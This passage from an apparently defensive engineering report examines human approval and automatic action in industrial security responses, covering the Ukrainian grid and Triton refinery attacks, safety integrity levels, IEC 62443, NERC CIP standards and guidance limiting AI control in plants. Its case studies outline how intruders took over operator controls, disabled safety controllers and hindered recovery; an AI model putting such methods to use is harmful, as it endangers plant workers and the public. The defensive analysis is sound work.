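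ICS-CERT's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* (2016), an official US alert, relies on interviews at six Ukrainian organisations. The investigating team couldn't review the technical evidence independently. SANS and E-ISAC's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016) combines public reports with SANS's own analysis. North American electricity companies use E-ISAC to share information about threats. The two accounts agree on the main events.

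The intruders had entered the companies' office networks more than six months earlier, using emails with malicious attachments. They stole passwords, reached the control networks through the companies' own remote-access connections, and learned how to use three different control systems. SANS and E-ISAC saw no sign that the companies were continuously monitoring their control networks for anything abnormal.

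The three attacks took place within 30 minutes of each other. At Kyivoblenergo, one of the distributors, the outage began at about 3:35 p.m. The intruders took over operators' workstations, which locked the operators out, and used the control software to open breakers. SANS and E-ISAC report that at least 27 substations went offline across the three companies. They consider that number too low, and their own summary lists 30 disconnected substations at Kyivoblenergo alone.

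The intruders also tried to slow the recovery. They corrupted the devices that passed commands from the control centres to the substations, so operators could not have closed the breakers remotely just by recovering a workstation. They wiped computers, scheduled some backup power supplies to switch off, and flooded at least one company's call centre with thousands of calls. SANS and E-ISAC first thought the calls were meant to stop customers from telling operators how far the outage extended, but later judged that they were more likely meant to frustrate customers.

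The companies switched to manual operation and restored power within several hours; Kyivoblenergo took three hours. Because the remote links were down, staff presumably had to go to the substations to operate the breakers. All three companies were still running under constraints two months later, when ICS-CERT published its alert.

The operators' judgement could do little to prevent the outage, because the intruders were using the operators' own controls. SANS and E-ISAC suggest that control software require confirmation before it operates a breaker. This would guard against accidental clicks, but an intruder who controls the workstation could probably confirm the command too, unless the confirmation has to come from another device. They also suggest limiting each workstation to part of the grid, for example one to the eastern breakers and another to the western ones. An intruder at one workstation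 could then open only half of the breakers, but so could an operator who had lost the other workstation in an emergency.

The Ukrainian operators could at least tell that something was wrong. If an attacker leaves the screen working but falsifies its readings, even a careful operator can make the wrong decision. In the simulated reactor attack described earlier, the sensor reported half the real pressure. An operator who checked a proposed shutdown against that reading would sensibly refuse it. ICS-CERT therefore advises companies to plan for safe operation or shutdown on the assumption that the control system is actively working against them. For approval mode, this means the request, the evidence and the approve button should not all depend on the system under suspicion.

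### How long plants could run by hand

The Ukrainian companies could still run their grids manually, but many others might not be able to for long. In a SANS survey, only 15% of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operations beyond 48 hours. The Operational Technology Cybersecurity Coalition, which campaigns for better OT security, cites the survey in a November 2026 report, which The IT Nerd (2026) describes in *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure*.

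The figure probably comes from the latest annual SANS survey, in which 40% of respondents didn't know whether their critical processes could run safely by hand for that long. If both figures come from the same question, the remaining 45% presumably expected to manage only partly or not at all.

Other SANS surveys gave more reassuring results. In one of the water sector, 61% of facilities had tested and confirmed that they could operate manually without their usual control systems, while 39% couldn't or weren't sure. In a 2023 survey, 56% of organisations had a documented and practised plan for running in a reduced or manual capacity during an incident. But neither question specified 48 hours, and running at reduced capacity is easier than fully sustaining operations. A plant can pass a brief manual test in quiet conditions and still be unable to operate that way for a week.

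Staffing is one likely reason. A water company with 20 normally unstaffed pumping stations would need 60 people a day to keep one person at each station around the clock in eight-hour shifts. It may have enough people for the first night but run short by the third.

Two days may also be too short, because SANS Institute (2025) reports that almost one in five incidents took more than a month to remediate fully. A plant doesn't necessarily lose its control system for all of that time, but recovery can still affect operations, as in Ukraine, where constraints remained after two months.

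### What might help

Explanations do not always prevent blind approval. Eleven of the students who accepted the wrong diagnosis had the contradictory readings in front of them, so showing people more evidence isn't enough. The six practitioners who tried GeCo's alerts rarely misinterpreted an attack, but only three recognised the false alarm. Bainbridge argues that an operator can follow how a computer reaches a decision only if it uses methods and a pace that a person can keep up with, even if these are technically less efficient. For a security response, a few fixed rules may therefore be easier to check than a well-written summary of a complicated model.

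Asking for the person's verdict before showing the software's looks more promising, since 13 of the 14 unaided students correctly diagnosed the fault the software misdiagnosed. But it takes longer. Bainbridge cites an experiment in which computer assistance made overall performance worse, because operators still made the decision themselves and then also had to check the computer. It makes sense to reserve this method for actions that could do serious harm, such as isolating a SCADA server, and for a sample of routine alerts.

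The evidence itself may also be false, and an independent instrument addresses that problem. Bainbridge supports a proposal to show the most important process readings on directly wired displays and leave the finer detail to computer screens. If an intruder took over the HMI, a wired gauge could still show the true level. But people may not act on what it shows. The pilots in the icing experiment followed wrong advice even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted it. A separate alarm that sounds when the gauge and the screen disagree would be harder to overlook.

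Some experimental evidence supports drills that include deliberately false advice. Manzey and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which 21% and 75% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis. People who had never experienced a failure of the software, for example during training, were more likely to accept its diagnoses without checking them properly. A verbal warning is a poor substitute for such drills, since the students in the life-support experiment had been warned.

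Bainbridge warns against artificially making a computer fail more often, because operators will stop trusting it. This is a good reason to use false advice only in simulators and exercises. A drill can also include false readings, so that operators practise deciding which to believe. Because failures affect people more than successes do, a few drills a year might be enough, but a plant would have to test how long the effect lasts.

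Rotating operators is hard to get right. People can watch a quiet screen attentively for only about half an hour, but they may need 15 to 30 minutes after arriving to understand what the process is doing. A plant that changed operators every half hour would rarely have anyone who was both alert and well informed. It is probably better to leave the watching to alarms and give operators other work that keeps them aware of the state of the process.

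Manual practice can be part of that work. Bainbridge suggests that operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or use a simulator if that is impractical. A simple simulator can teach how the process generally behaves, but learning accurate, fast reactions requires a realistic one. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so Bainbridge argues that training for extreme situations must teach general strategies rather than specific responses. The life-support experiment supports letting people carry out some steps themselves, although this added about seven seconds per fault.

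If a process can fail within a few seconds and without warning, neither practice nor good awareness will help the operator. Bainbridge concludes that such a process needs a reliable automatic response, however much it costs, and that nobody should build the process if that is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

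## Safety systems that act without asking anyone

Power grids and process plants have long had the kind of automatic equipment Bainbridge calls for, including protective relays, under-frequency load shedding and safety instrumented systems (SIS). Engineers let this equipment act without human approval because each device does a narrow job that they can specify exactly, test, and keep separate from everything else.

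### Simple, separate and tested

A basic overcurrent relay compares the current on a line with a preset limit. If the line normally carries up to 400 amperes and a short circuit drives several thousand through it, the relay can open the breaker without any information about the rest of the grid. A technician can check the relay by injecting a test current and timing the response.

Load shedding uses a similarly simple measurement, the grid's frequency, which falls when generation can't meet demand. On a 50-hertz grid, relays might disconnect 5% of demand at 49 hertz and further blocks at lower frequencies. Load shedding resembles a pre-authorised playbook in that engineers choose the blocks in advance, so nobody has to decide during the emergency which districts lose power.

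The first part of IEC 61511, the process-plant standard for safety instrumented systems (IEC, 2003), requires enough separation that the ordinary control system can't compromise the safety functions. After a trip, the process must normally stay in its safe state until someone resets the system. Operators must also normally have a manual stop, such as a push button, that works without the safety system's logic. A 2016 edition has replaced this text, but these principles remain central to the field.

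Engineers also choose what happens when the protection itself fails. In many plants, air pressure or electric power holds a safety valve open against a spring, so the valve closes if the supply fails. Most protective relays, by contrast, need battery power to open a breaker. A failed relay therefore leaves the line connected, so grid companies monitor the batteries and install backup relays that can clear the fault a little later. IEC 61511 similarly requires backup power and fault detection for plant equipment that doesn't go to its safe state when it loses power.

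### Why a grid has no simple safe state

For many reactor vessels, cutting off the feed and the heat lets the contents cool and the pressure fall. The company loses production, but the danger decreases, so designers can let the safety system act on fairly slight evidence. But some reactions keep producing heat after the feed stops and still need cooling. IEC 61511 requires designers to define the safe state for each safety function and to identify states that are safe separately but dangerous together, such as several vessels releasing gas into one flare.

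Disconnecting everything on a grid would protect the lines and generators, but hospitals would depend on emergency generators and many water pumps would stop. Restoring power could take many hours, as it did after the Iberian blackout. Protecting one machine can also harm the grid. A generator that disconnects because of abnormal voltage is safe, but the grid loses its output and any voltage control it was providing.

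Grid protection is therefore designed to disconnect as little as possible. A relay isolates one faulty line, and load shedding cuts off some customers to keep the rest supplied. An automated security response on a grid needs to be just as selective, whereas one for a reactor vessel can often shut the process down even when the threat is uncertain.

### From hazards to integrity levels

Manufacturers mostly use the general standard, IEC 61508, to develop safety equipment, while plant owners and engineering companies use IEC 61511 to install and run it. The textbook chapter *Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026) explains how both standards start from an analysis of what could go wrong.

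In a hazard and operability study, specialists in design, operation and maintenance go through a plant section by section. They combine quantities such as flow, pressure and level with words such as "no", "more" and "reverse" to describe possible deviations, then look for the causes and consequences of each. When they consider "more pressure" in a vessel that separates gas from liquid, they might find that an outlet valve could close by mistake and cause an explosion. They then list the existing protection and estimate how often the valve might fail this way.

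The company then compares the estimated frequency of an accident with the frequency it can tolerate. In one of Lundteigen's examples, a tank would exceed its design pressure once every 5 years without protection, and the company tolerates this once every 10,000 years, so it has to reduce the frequency by a factor of 2,000. A single safety function would do this if it failed once in 2,000 demands, which are occasions when it has to act. A function that fails once in 100 demands would also be enough if combined with independent protection that fails once in 20.

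A safety integrity level (SIL) specifies how reliable a safety function must be. The table gives the levels for functions that average less than one demand a year.

| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Reduction in accident frequency |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1% to 10% | 10 to 100 times |
| SIL 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 100 to 1,000 times |
| SIL 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 1,000 to 10,000 times |
| SIL 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 10,000 to 100,000 times |

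For functions that act more often or continuously, the standards limit dangerous failures per hour instead. SIL 4 is rare in process plants, and under IEC 61511 designers should avoid relying on it where they reasonably can. It is more common in railway signalling.

A safety integrity level (SIL) applies to a complete function, such as closing an inlet valve when pressure is too high, so a controller with a SIL certificate doesn't by itself make the function reliable. Higher levels also require stricter rules for hardware, software and working procedures. These rules matter because the calculated probability of failure leaves out some causes, such as a programming mistake that affects every copy of a controller.

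### Proof tests and false trips

A safety valve may stay open for years, and if it sticks, nobody may notice until it has to close. A proof test reveals such hidden failures by operating the function deliberately. For one device with a constant failure rate, the average probability of failure on demand is roughly

*hidden dangerous failures per year × years between tests ÷ 2*

The formula divides by two because a failure occurs, on average, halfway between tests. If a valve sticks once in 50 years and the plant tests it every year, the probability is 1%. Testing it every six months lowers the probability to 0.5%, and testing it every three years raises it to 3%. Plants are supposed to record failures and recalculate the probability during operation. Lundteigen points out that more frequent testing can compensate for an unreliable valve but doesn't make the valve more reliable.

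IEC 61511 also requires designers to specify the highest acceptable rate of false trips. Designers often reduce false trips by using several sensors and requiring a certain number to agree. Suppose each sensor misses 2% of real dangers and gives a false trip signal once every ten years, and staff repair a faulty sensor within a day. If the sensors fail independently, the results are roughly as follows.

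| Sensors that must signal a trip | Real dangers missed | False trips |
|---|---|---|
| The only one | 2% | One in 10 years |
| Either of two | 0.04% | One in 5 years |
| Both of two | 4% | One in 18,000 years |
| Any two of three | 0.12% | One in 6,000 years |

Two out of three is popular because it reduces both kinds of error. The very long intervals shouldn't be taken literally, since one badly calibrated test instrument could throw off all three sensors. Still, intrusion detectors raise false alarms far more often. Even GeCo averaged one a day on the SWaT testbed, and few owners would have kept using it if each false alarm had tripped a plant.

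### What an operator's response is worth

A plant can also count an operator's response to an alarm as protection. The guidance part of IEC 61511 (IEC, 2003) allows a company to claim that this response makes an accident up to ten times less frequent, which assumes that the operator fails at least once in ten alarms.

To claim that an operator's response to an alarm reduces risk, a company needs a written description of what the operator should do, and the operator needs training and enough time to act. The alarm can't use a sensor that belongs to the safety instrumented system, or a control sensor whose failure could cause the danger. To claim more than a tenfold reduction, the company has to design the whole chain to IEC 61511, including the sensor, the alarm display, the human response and the equipment the operator uses.

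Engineers disagree about how much credit to give the operator. According to *Using Alarms As An Independent Layer of Protection*, some give none, while others claim a risk reduction of more than a factor of ten. A fixed factor is crude because it covers both an operator with an hour to close one valve and one with five minutes to work out which of ten alarms matters.

Approving a security response will often not meet these conditions. The recovery margin may be too short, and the correct response may depend on facts that nobody wrote down in advance. In the life-support experiment described earlier, 43% of the students using software followed its wrong diagnosis, more than four times the 10% failure rate implied by a factor of ten. That figure doesn't apply directly here, because the students' task was harder than following a written procedure after a clear alarm. An alert that tells the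 operator to check one tank limit and switch one pump to local control might qualify for the credit, provided the operator has time and can check the level on an independent gauge.

### One accident in 10,000 years

Layers of protection analysis combines these estimates. Suppose a pressure controller fails dangerously once in ten years. This is close to the lowest rate a plant can assume for an ordinary control system, because IEC 61511 doesn't allow a claim below one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours (about 11 years) unless the controller meets the standard.

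Suppose also that an operator fails to respond correctly to one alarm in ten, and the safety system fails once in a hundred demands. The expected accident frequency is

*0.1 per year × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 per year*

or one accident in 10,000 years. Lundteigen reports that the offshore oil and gas industry often uses this figure as its limit for losing a main safety function, such as the control room or the escape routes. For individual events that could lead to such a loss, the limit is often ten times stricter. The plant would then need another layer that fails no more than once in ten demands, such as a mechanical relief valve.

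The multiplication is valid only if the layers fail independently. If the operator's alarm and the safety system both depend on the same pipe, one blockage can defeat both, and the true accident frequency will be much higher than the calculated one. IEC 61511 therefore requires designers to assess how separate and how different the layers are. One of its examples of a shared failure is material that blocks both the relief valves and the safety system's sensors.

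An attacker can create this kind of shared failure on purpose. Koelemij describes how one attack can disturb the process, mislead the operator and weaken the safeguards at the same time. The next table uses the same failure rates to show the chance of an accident once an attacker has caused a demand.

| What else the attacker disables | Chance of an accident |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 in 1,000 |
| The operator's alarm | 1 in 100 |
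| The safety system | 1 in 10 |
| Both | Almost certain |

If an attack of the last kind succeeded once in 1,000 years, it would cause ten times as many accidents as all the ordinary failures in the calculation. Nobody has the data to tell whether the true rate is once in 1,000 years or once in 50, and the rate could change whenever a new group becomes interested in the plant. Buying a more reliable safety controller wouldn't help much, because the attack doesn't depend on the controller failing by chance.

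A spring-loaded relief valve helps more, since an intruder can't reprogram it over a network. If it works nine times in ten, an attacker who controls all the electronics causes an accident in only one attempt in ten. This assumes the valve is large enough for the flow the attacker can create, which designers may not have considered if they sized it for ordinary failures.

### Triton, 2017

In 2017, intruders reached the control network and the safety system at Petro Rabigh, a refinery and petrochemical complex in Saudi Arabia. Their malware, called Triton or Trisis, targeted Schneider Electric's Triconex safety controllers. The controllers protected equipment such as burners and sulphur recovery units, where a failure could have caused an explosion or released toxic hydrogen sulphide.

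Idaho National Laboratory's *Case Study* (2022) reports that the intruders entered the business network through a badly configured firewall by May 2017. Around 29 May, they used stolen credentials to reach a control-system engineering workstation connected to the safety controllers. Dark Reading's *Indictment of Russian National Offers Glimpse Into Methodical Targeting of Energy Firm* reports that the controllers accepted new code only when a physical key was in the "program" position, but staff had left the key in that position on some controllers. The 2003 edition of IEC 61511 had advised that plants might need to disconnect engineering tools from safety systems during normal operation.

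Around 2 June, an early version of the malware caused a fault in one controller, and within minutes the safety system shut down the refinery. The shutdown was attributed to a mechanical fault, and the plant restarted after a week.

People involved disagree about who missed the attack. In Dark Reading's *Triton/Trisis Attack Was More Widespread Than Publicly Known* (2019), Julian Gutmanis, who worked on the later investigation, says Schneider wrongly blamed a mechanical failure and should have examined the rest of the plant. Schneider replied that it had not been on site. It said the customer had removed the controller's main processors and sent them to a laboratory in California, and that cutting the power had erased their memory. The laboratory could test only whether the processors worked, and they did. But E&E News reports that Schneider's specialists also ran tests at the plant.

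In both accounts, a controller with no apparent defect had stopped a refinery, and nobody had established why. Idaho National Laboratory counts 14 signs of the intrusion that staff had a relatively good chance of noticing in the 90 days before the second shutdown. Investigators later found remote sessions running from the business network to the engineering workstations, and antivirus software had flagged traffic from a password-stealing tool. The people examining the controller were looking for a broken part, but a security analyst with this information might have suspected an attack.

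The intruders used the next two months to develop the malware. They installed an updated version, which copied itself to other safety controllers within hours. At 7:43 p.m. on 4 August, the safety system shut the plant down again. Responders found that a built-in check had failed because the program code in redundant processors no longer matched. Idaho National Laboratory says six controllers started the shutdown, while E&E News says two shutdown systems acted and at least six controllers were infected.

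Staff in the control room had seen nothing unusual on their screens or in the plant. If the safety system had needed their approval, they would have had good reason to refuse, and the refinery would have kept running with safety controllers that intruders could alter. The check that caught the attack only compared copies of the code and stopped the process when they differed. It worked because the attackers, who apparently didn't intend to cause a shutdown, made an error, and Gutmanis says the company "got lucky". A more carefully written version of the attackers' code might have passed the check.

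This time, Petro Rabigh suspected more than a mechanical fault and called in a team from Saudi Aramco, one of its owners. At first, the team couldn't rule out an insider. The intruders deleted traces of the malware and tried to keep their access. When the company changed passwords and introduced login codes sent by text message, the intruders redirected some of the codes to themselves. The plant restarted on 14 August, but Schneider, Aramco and the security company FireEye kept investigating for months.

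Idaho National Laboratory estimates the revenue lost in the ten-day outage at about $938,000. That figure seems far too low, since Petro Rabigh had sales of more than $9 billion a year, or about $1 million an hour. Even a partial outage of that length would probably have cost much more.

A March 2022 press release from the U.S. Department of Justice, *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns*, describes charges against an employee of a Russian defence ministry research institute. Prosecutors allege that he and others designed Triton to stop the safety system from working while everything appeared normal. No court has tested the allegation. If it is correct, the attackers were preparing to remove one layer of protection without the operators' knowledge, and they already had access to the control system, which could create the conditions that require the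 safety system to act.

According to Dark Reading's summary of the indictment, the accused returned to the network weeks after the second shutdown and searched for records of how the refinery had responded. A company should therefore protect its response plans as carefully as its control programs. CERT-EU (2019), the EU institutions' cybersecurity team, relayed a FireEye report that the same attackers had also been inside a facility other than Petro Rabigh for almost a year before reaching its safety system's engineering workstation.

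Human judgement could also have made a difference after the first shutdown, because the safety system had already put the process in a safe state and staff had time to investigate before resetting it. A plant could require a security check of the engineering workstation after any unexplained safety trip. This would prolong some expensive outages, usually without finding anything, but it might have exposed Triton two months earlier.

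### Could a learned detector earn an integrity level?

Lundteigen states that the current edition of IEC 61508, from 2010, does not permit AI in safety functions. The main difficulty is that engineers can't check a learned model in the usual way. Its training data take the place of an explicit specification, nobody can review its logic line by line, and it may behave unexpectedly in conditions the data didn't cover. The 2003 edition of IEC 61511 has a narrower ban. If a company wants to use a general-purpose controller for a SIL 2 function because of its good record elsewhere, an assessment has to show that the controller "does not use artificial intelligence".

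Engineers raised similar objections to ordinary software in the 1980s. Many preferred hardwired relays, which were easier to understand and verify, and there was no accepted method for developing safety-critical programs until IEC 61508 provided one in 1998. AI might gain acceptance in the same way, but it lacks the written instructions that let a reviewer compare an ordinary program with its specification.

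ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, classifies AI technology and how designers use it. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) reproduces the report unchanged. Class I covers AI that engineers can develop and review under existing safety standards. Class II needs additional methods, and no adequate methods were known for Class III when the report came out. A deep-learning model is likely to fall into Class II or III. GeCo's fitted equations might be easier to assess because an engineer can read them.

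The report also assigns a usage level based on how much the AI can affect safety. The examples here apply these levels to a waterworks.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, can make its decisions | A detector that trips the pump |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, can't make its decisions | A model that reports a worn safety sensor |
| B1 and B2 | Used only to develop the safety system | A tool that helps write its program |
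| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | A detector that lowers the tank's normal limit |
| D | Separated so that it can't affect the safety function | A detector that only alerts an analyst |

At level D, existing safety methods are enough for any class because the separation provides the assurance, and a model can keep learning while in use. At levels A to C, the report allows only models that have finished learning, and it offers no adequate way to use Class III.

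A successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, was still in development in July 2026, according to Lundteigen. It entered the work programme in May 2024, with a first part devoted to requirements. Voting and comments on a committee draft of the third part, which gives examples, closed on 11 April 2026. BSI, the British standards body, says the scope includes machine learning and general considerations on how security threats can affect the safety of an AI system.

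Better methods for developing AI would not show that a detector catches enough attacks. Even SIL 1 requires the whole safety function, including the detector and the valve, to work more than 90% of the time. GeCo exceeded 90% on only one of its four datasets, and that dataset contained just 14 attacks. To be 95% confident that a detector misses fewer than 10% of attacks, a tester needs 29 detections in a row, or 299 for the 1% limit that SIL 2 requires. Each detection also has to come early enough for the process to recover. In the replayed attacks of Abbas and colleagues, the better of two detectors achieved this only 28% of the time.

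Even 299 detections would be little evidence that a detector can catch an attacker who studies it and looks for methods it misses. Proof tests work for valves because a valve that closes in a test will probably close next month too, but an intruder can change methods between the test and the attack. The case for putting a learned detector inside a safety function is therefore weak, even if its average performance improves a great deal.

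It could still be useful at level D, where it alerts people, or at level C, where it makes limited changes while the safety system remains in place. But level C needs its own hazard analysis, because a mistaken response can create demands on the safety system. In the earlier calculation, the control system caused one demand in ten years. If the software's responses to false alerts caused two more demands every year, the expected accident frequency would rise from one in 10,000 years to one in about 480.

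## Security standards and laws on response and human oversight

Functional safety standards specify how reliably a protective system must act. Security standards and laws for the same plants mostly require companies to detect intrusions and plan a response, and let them choose between approval, veto and automatic mode. However, several limit what a response may interrupt, and the EU's AI Act may require human oversight of some response software.

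### IEC 62443 and essential functions

IEC 62443 is the main international series of security standards for industrial control systems, with separate parts for plant owners, suppliers and installers. It is voluntary unless a contract or regulator requires it. Part 3-3, published in 2013, lists what a complete control system must be able to do, with requirements graded by security level from SL 1 for accidental misuse to SL 4 for attackers with specialist skills and ample resources. These levels describe the attacker and are unrelated to the failure probabilities used to define safety integrity levels.

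Under one of its basic rules, security measures must not harm the essential functions of a high-availability control system unless a risk assessment supports doing so. Essential functions are those that keep people, the environment and the equipment safe and the process available. They include the safety system's protection, control of the process, and the operator's ability to see and adjust the process.

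This rules out some responses that are routine in an office. The system must never lock an account that an essential function needs, even temporarily. Otherwise, an intruder could lock the operator out of the HMI by typing the wrong password a few times. Login checks must not stop a safety system from acting, and recording operators' actions must not noticeably slow their commands.

From SL 3 upwards, a control system must also support island mode and fail-close. In island mode, it blocks all communication across its boundary, for example because staff have found an intruder in the office network. With fail-close, the boundary device blocks all communication if it breaks down. Essential functions must continue in both cases.

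At the water works, the effect depends on where the boundary is. If it encloses the PLC, the SCADA server and an operator's screen, someone on site can run the plant normally in island mode. If the only operator works in a regional control centre outside the boundary, the pump keeps running but nobody can monitor the tank. Fail-close is also dangerous at an unstaffed site, because an attacker who crashes the firewall cuts off the people who could help.

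Part 3-3 doesn't specify whether a person or software should trigger island mode. But if a plant has tested its essential functions in island mode, the harm C from cutting the link to the office on a false alert is much lower, so veto or even automatic mode is easier to justify for this action.

If an attack prevents normal operation, the system must be able to set its outputs to a state chosen in advance, such as off or the last good value. At SL 4, it must also support two-person approval for actions that could seriously affect the process. The accompanying guidance advises against two-person approval where safety depends on an immediate response, as in an emergency shutdown.

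### When the safety and security teams disagree

A sound security response can still undermine a plant's safety calculations. The plant in the earlier example expected one accident in 10,000 years, partly because the operator responded correctly to nine alarms in ten. If the operator's alarm passes through the SCADA server, and the security team's playbook isolates that server whenever malware is detected, the alarm can't reach the operator during the isolation, and accidents become ten times as likely.

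Neither team would find this problem by checking only its own work. IEC TR 63069, a 2019 technical report, offers a framework for comparing the two teams' work. Under this framework, security measures should protect safety functions from interference, safety measures should not weaken security, and the two should be compatible. Safety and security specialists assess risks separately, then compare the results and resolve any conflicts. For the SCADA server, they might install an alarm that works without the server before they allow it to be isolated.

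ISA-TR84.00.09, a technical report from the International Society of Automation, integrates safety and security more closely by adding security tasks to each stage of the IEC 61511 safety lifecycle, from the first hazard study to maintenance and later modifications. This should reveal conflicts earlier, when moving an alarm only means changing a drawing. Separate assessments are easier to organise, but they depend heavily on the comparison at the end. A company can easily leave response playbooks out of that comparison because security staff often write them years after the plant was built.

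Both reports are advisory, but the 2016 edition of IEC 61511 requires a security risk assessment of the safety system. A company that follows it therefore has to consider safety and security together in some way.

### NIST's cautions on active response

NIST wrote its OT guide, SP 800-82 (currently revision 3), for US federal agencies, and private companies can use it voluntarily. An appendix adapts NIST's general catalogue of security controls to OT, and several of the changes make responses less automatic.

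The general catalogue calls for a limit on failed login attempts, usually enforced by locking the account. For systems where operators must stay logged on at all times, the OT guide suggests recording the failed attempts and alerting security staff instead. It keeps the limit for accounts and computers that aren't needed for continuous operation. The water works could therefore lock an administrator's account automatically, but should only raise an alert about the operator's.

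Under the guide, organisations also choose how a boundary device should fail. This is more flexible than the fail-close requirement of IEC 62443, and suits an unstaffed pumping station whose operator depends on the link. The guide also recommends written fail-safe procedures that match particular failures to particular actions, and monitoring tools that don't slow the control system. These recommendations don't prohibit automatic blocking, but they do mean that a plant should decide and test in advance what the software may block.

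### CIP-008: planning the response to an incident

Grid companies in North America must follow reliability standards written by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC). In the United States, these standards become enforceable once the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them. The cybersecurity standards, called Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards, cover the bulk electric system, which is roughly the transmission grid and larger power stations. They classify its control systems as high, medium or low impact.

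CIP-008-6, the version of the incident response standard now in force, requires companies with high- or medium-impact systems to have a plan for identifying, classifying and responding to incidents. They must test the plan at least every 15 months, which they can do on paper, and record what they learned within 90 days. The plan must include procedures for handling an incident, such as containment and recovery, but each company decides what those procedures are. For example, a company could authorize either a shift supervisor or a program to isolate a substation.

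NERC's successor standard, *CIP-008-7*, still requires the plan to set out roles and responsibilities, and extends it to hardware that several virtual machines share. The standard is apparently one of a package of eleven that FERC approved in March 2026. Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026) says the package takes effect on 1 April 2028. But it also quotes a rule that sets the date at the start of the first quarter to begin 24 months after 26 May 2026, which would be 1 July 2028.

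### CIP-015: monitoring without compulsory blocking

Earlier CIP standards concentrated on the electronic security perimeter, the boundary around a company's critical control networks. FERC's *Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standard CIP-015-1* (2025), the order approving the new standard, explains that the earlier standards did not require anyone to look for harm that a supplier or employee with permission to enter could do inside the perimeter.

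NERC's *CIP-015-1* fills the gap by requiring companies to collect data on network activity inside the perimeter, detect anomalies in it, and evaluate them "to determine further action(s)". Companies must also keep the data about each anomaly until they have finished dealing with it, and protect the records from deletion by an intruder. The standard covers all high-impact systems, and medium-impact systems reachable from outside the perimeter over an ordinary two-way network connection.

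Most local distributors are exempt. One exception is a distributor whose regulated load-shedding system can disconnect at least 300 MW without an operator starting it, if the distributor's control systems also have a high enough impact rating. This is one of the few cases in which the rules require closer supervision because a system acts automatically.

NERC's *Technical Rationale Project 2025-02 Internal Network Security Monitoring Standard Revision* (2025), a non-binding explanation by the drafting team, states that CIP-015-1 does not require prevention, so "further action" need not include blocking. A company may add prevention, for example through software-defined networking, but many monitoring products are passive so that they can't disturb the equipment. The document's examples of further action are escalating the incident, investigating more, adjusting the detector and doing nothing.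 A company can evaluate an anomaly by following a playbook or consulting operational staff, so it doesn't have to call the control room.

The standard sets no time limit for this evaluation, but the drafting team notes that the CIP rules identify critical control systems by whether they could affect the grid's reliability within 15 minutes. In the earlier queue example, an analyst who received three alerts an hour needed 20 minutes on average to reach a verdict. A company could therefore comply with the standard and still finish checking an alert after an attack had disrupted the grid.

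NERC also expects many false alerts until a company has tuned its detectors. In the drafters' opinion, a company can suppress alerts during turbine maintenance, and sometimes during storms or operational upsets, without breaking the rules. This spares analysts many false alarms, and it would also stop automatic software from reacting to a contractor's laptop. But a storm is a good time for an attack, and maintenance brings extra people and computers into the plant. It would be safer to suppress only the alerts that the planned work should produce, and to require approval for any automatic response until the work ends.

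### More systems to monitor by 2031

FERC's order, which took effect on 2 September 2025, found the standard's scope too narrow. An attacker might first take over a system that controls electronic or physical access, such as a firewall or a badge server, and then send traffic into the perimeter as if it were trusted. FERC gave NERC 12 months to extend monitoring to those access-control systems outside the perimeter. *Summary of Proposed Reliability Standard* (2026), from Ontario's grid operator, IESO, reports that 87% of the weighted industry vote supported the resulting standard, CIP-015-2.

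FERC approved the new version of the standard on 10 August 2026, according to *FERC Approves NERC CIP-015-2* by Dragos, a company that sells OT monitoring. The deadlines for American companies are now as follows.

| Deadline | Networks that companies must monitor |
|---|---|
| 1 October 2028 | Control systems at main and backup control centres |
| 1 October 2029 | Access-control systems for those centres; CIP-015-2 replaces CIP-015-1 |
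| 1 October 2030 | Medium-impact control systems elsewhere, such as substations and power stations |
| 1 October 2031 | Access-control systems for those other sites |

Inside Privacy's *FERC Finalizes New Internal Network Security Monitoring Requirements for Bulk Electric Systems* explains that the first date is the start of the first quarter at least 36 months after the order took effect. Canadian provinces apply NERC standards through their own procedures. In Ontario, the energy regulator's review period for CIP-015-2 ran until 31 October 2026.

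Dragos reports that only 46% of the OT environments it assessed had adequate network monitoring. The company would benefit from a low figure, and its customers may not be typical, but the long timetable suggests that regulators also expect a lot of installation work. Many companies will therefore acquire their first internal detectors over the next five years. They will need experience with false alerts before they can sensibly connect those detectors to anything that blocks traffic.

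### Advice on AI in control systems

The December 2025 guidance by CISA, the Australian Signals Directorate and their partners is voluntary and covers all kinds of AI in OT. It advises limiting active control by AI without a human in the loop. This advice clearly applies to software that can restart a controller, but applies more weakly to software that only blocks an address on the office network.

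For AI that updates control logic, CISA and its partners recommend setting points for human intervention based on safety thresholds, changes of state or readings from an alternative sensor. At the water works, software might lower the tank's upper limit on its own within a narrow range, but need approval if the pump is running or if two level sensors give different readings. A person would then make the decisions where an error would do the most harm, without having to approve every adjustment.

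The agencies want owners to know how often a system raises false alarms and misses real problems, and to compare the false alarms with the base rate of real problems. The example detector described earlier produces about 100 false alerts for each real one.

Owners should also set performance and safety thresholds at which a process returns to non-AI systems, and plan how to bypass or replace the AI. For instance, a response tool could revert to fixed blocking rules after three wrong proposals in a week. This works only if the rules are current and staff have practised using them. The guidance also calls for logs that distinguish the AI's actions from those of people and other machines, so that investigators can tell whether a program or an operator stopped a pump.

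The agencies write that "humans are responsible for functional safety" but don't say which humans. If a program wrongly isolates a SCADA server, the plant manager who enabled it, the engineer who set its limits and the supplier may blame one another. The agencies advise owners to define these roles in advance and to make suppliers disclose any sign that their AI can take inappropriate action. They also judge that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT. Security software suppliers, including Nozomi Networks, contributed to the document, so this caution comes partly from companies with a stake in selling automation.

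### Zero trust without locking out the operator

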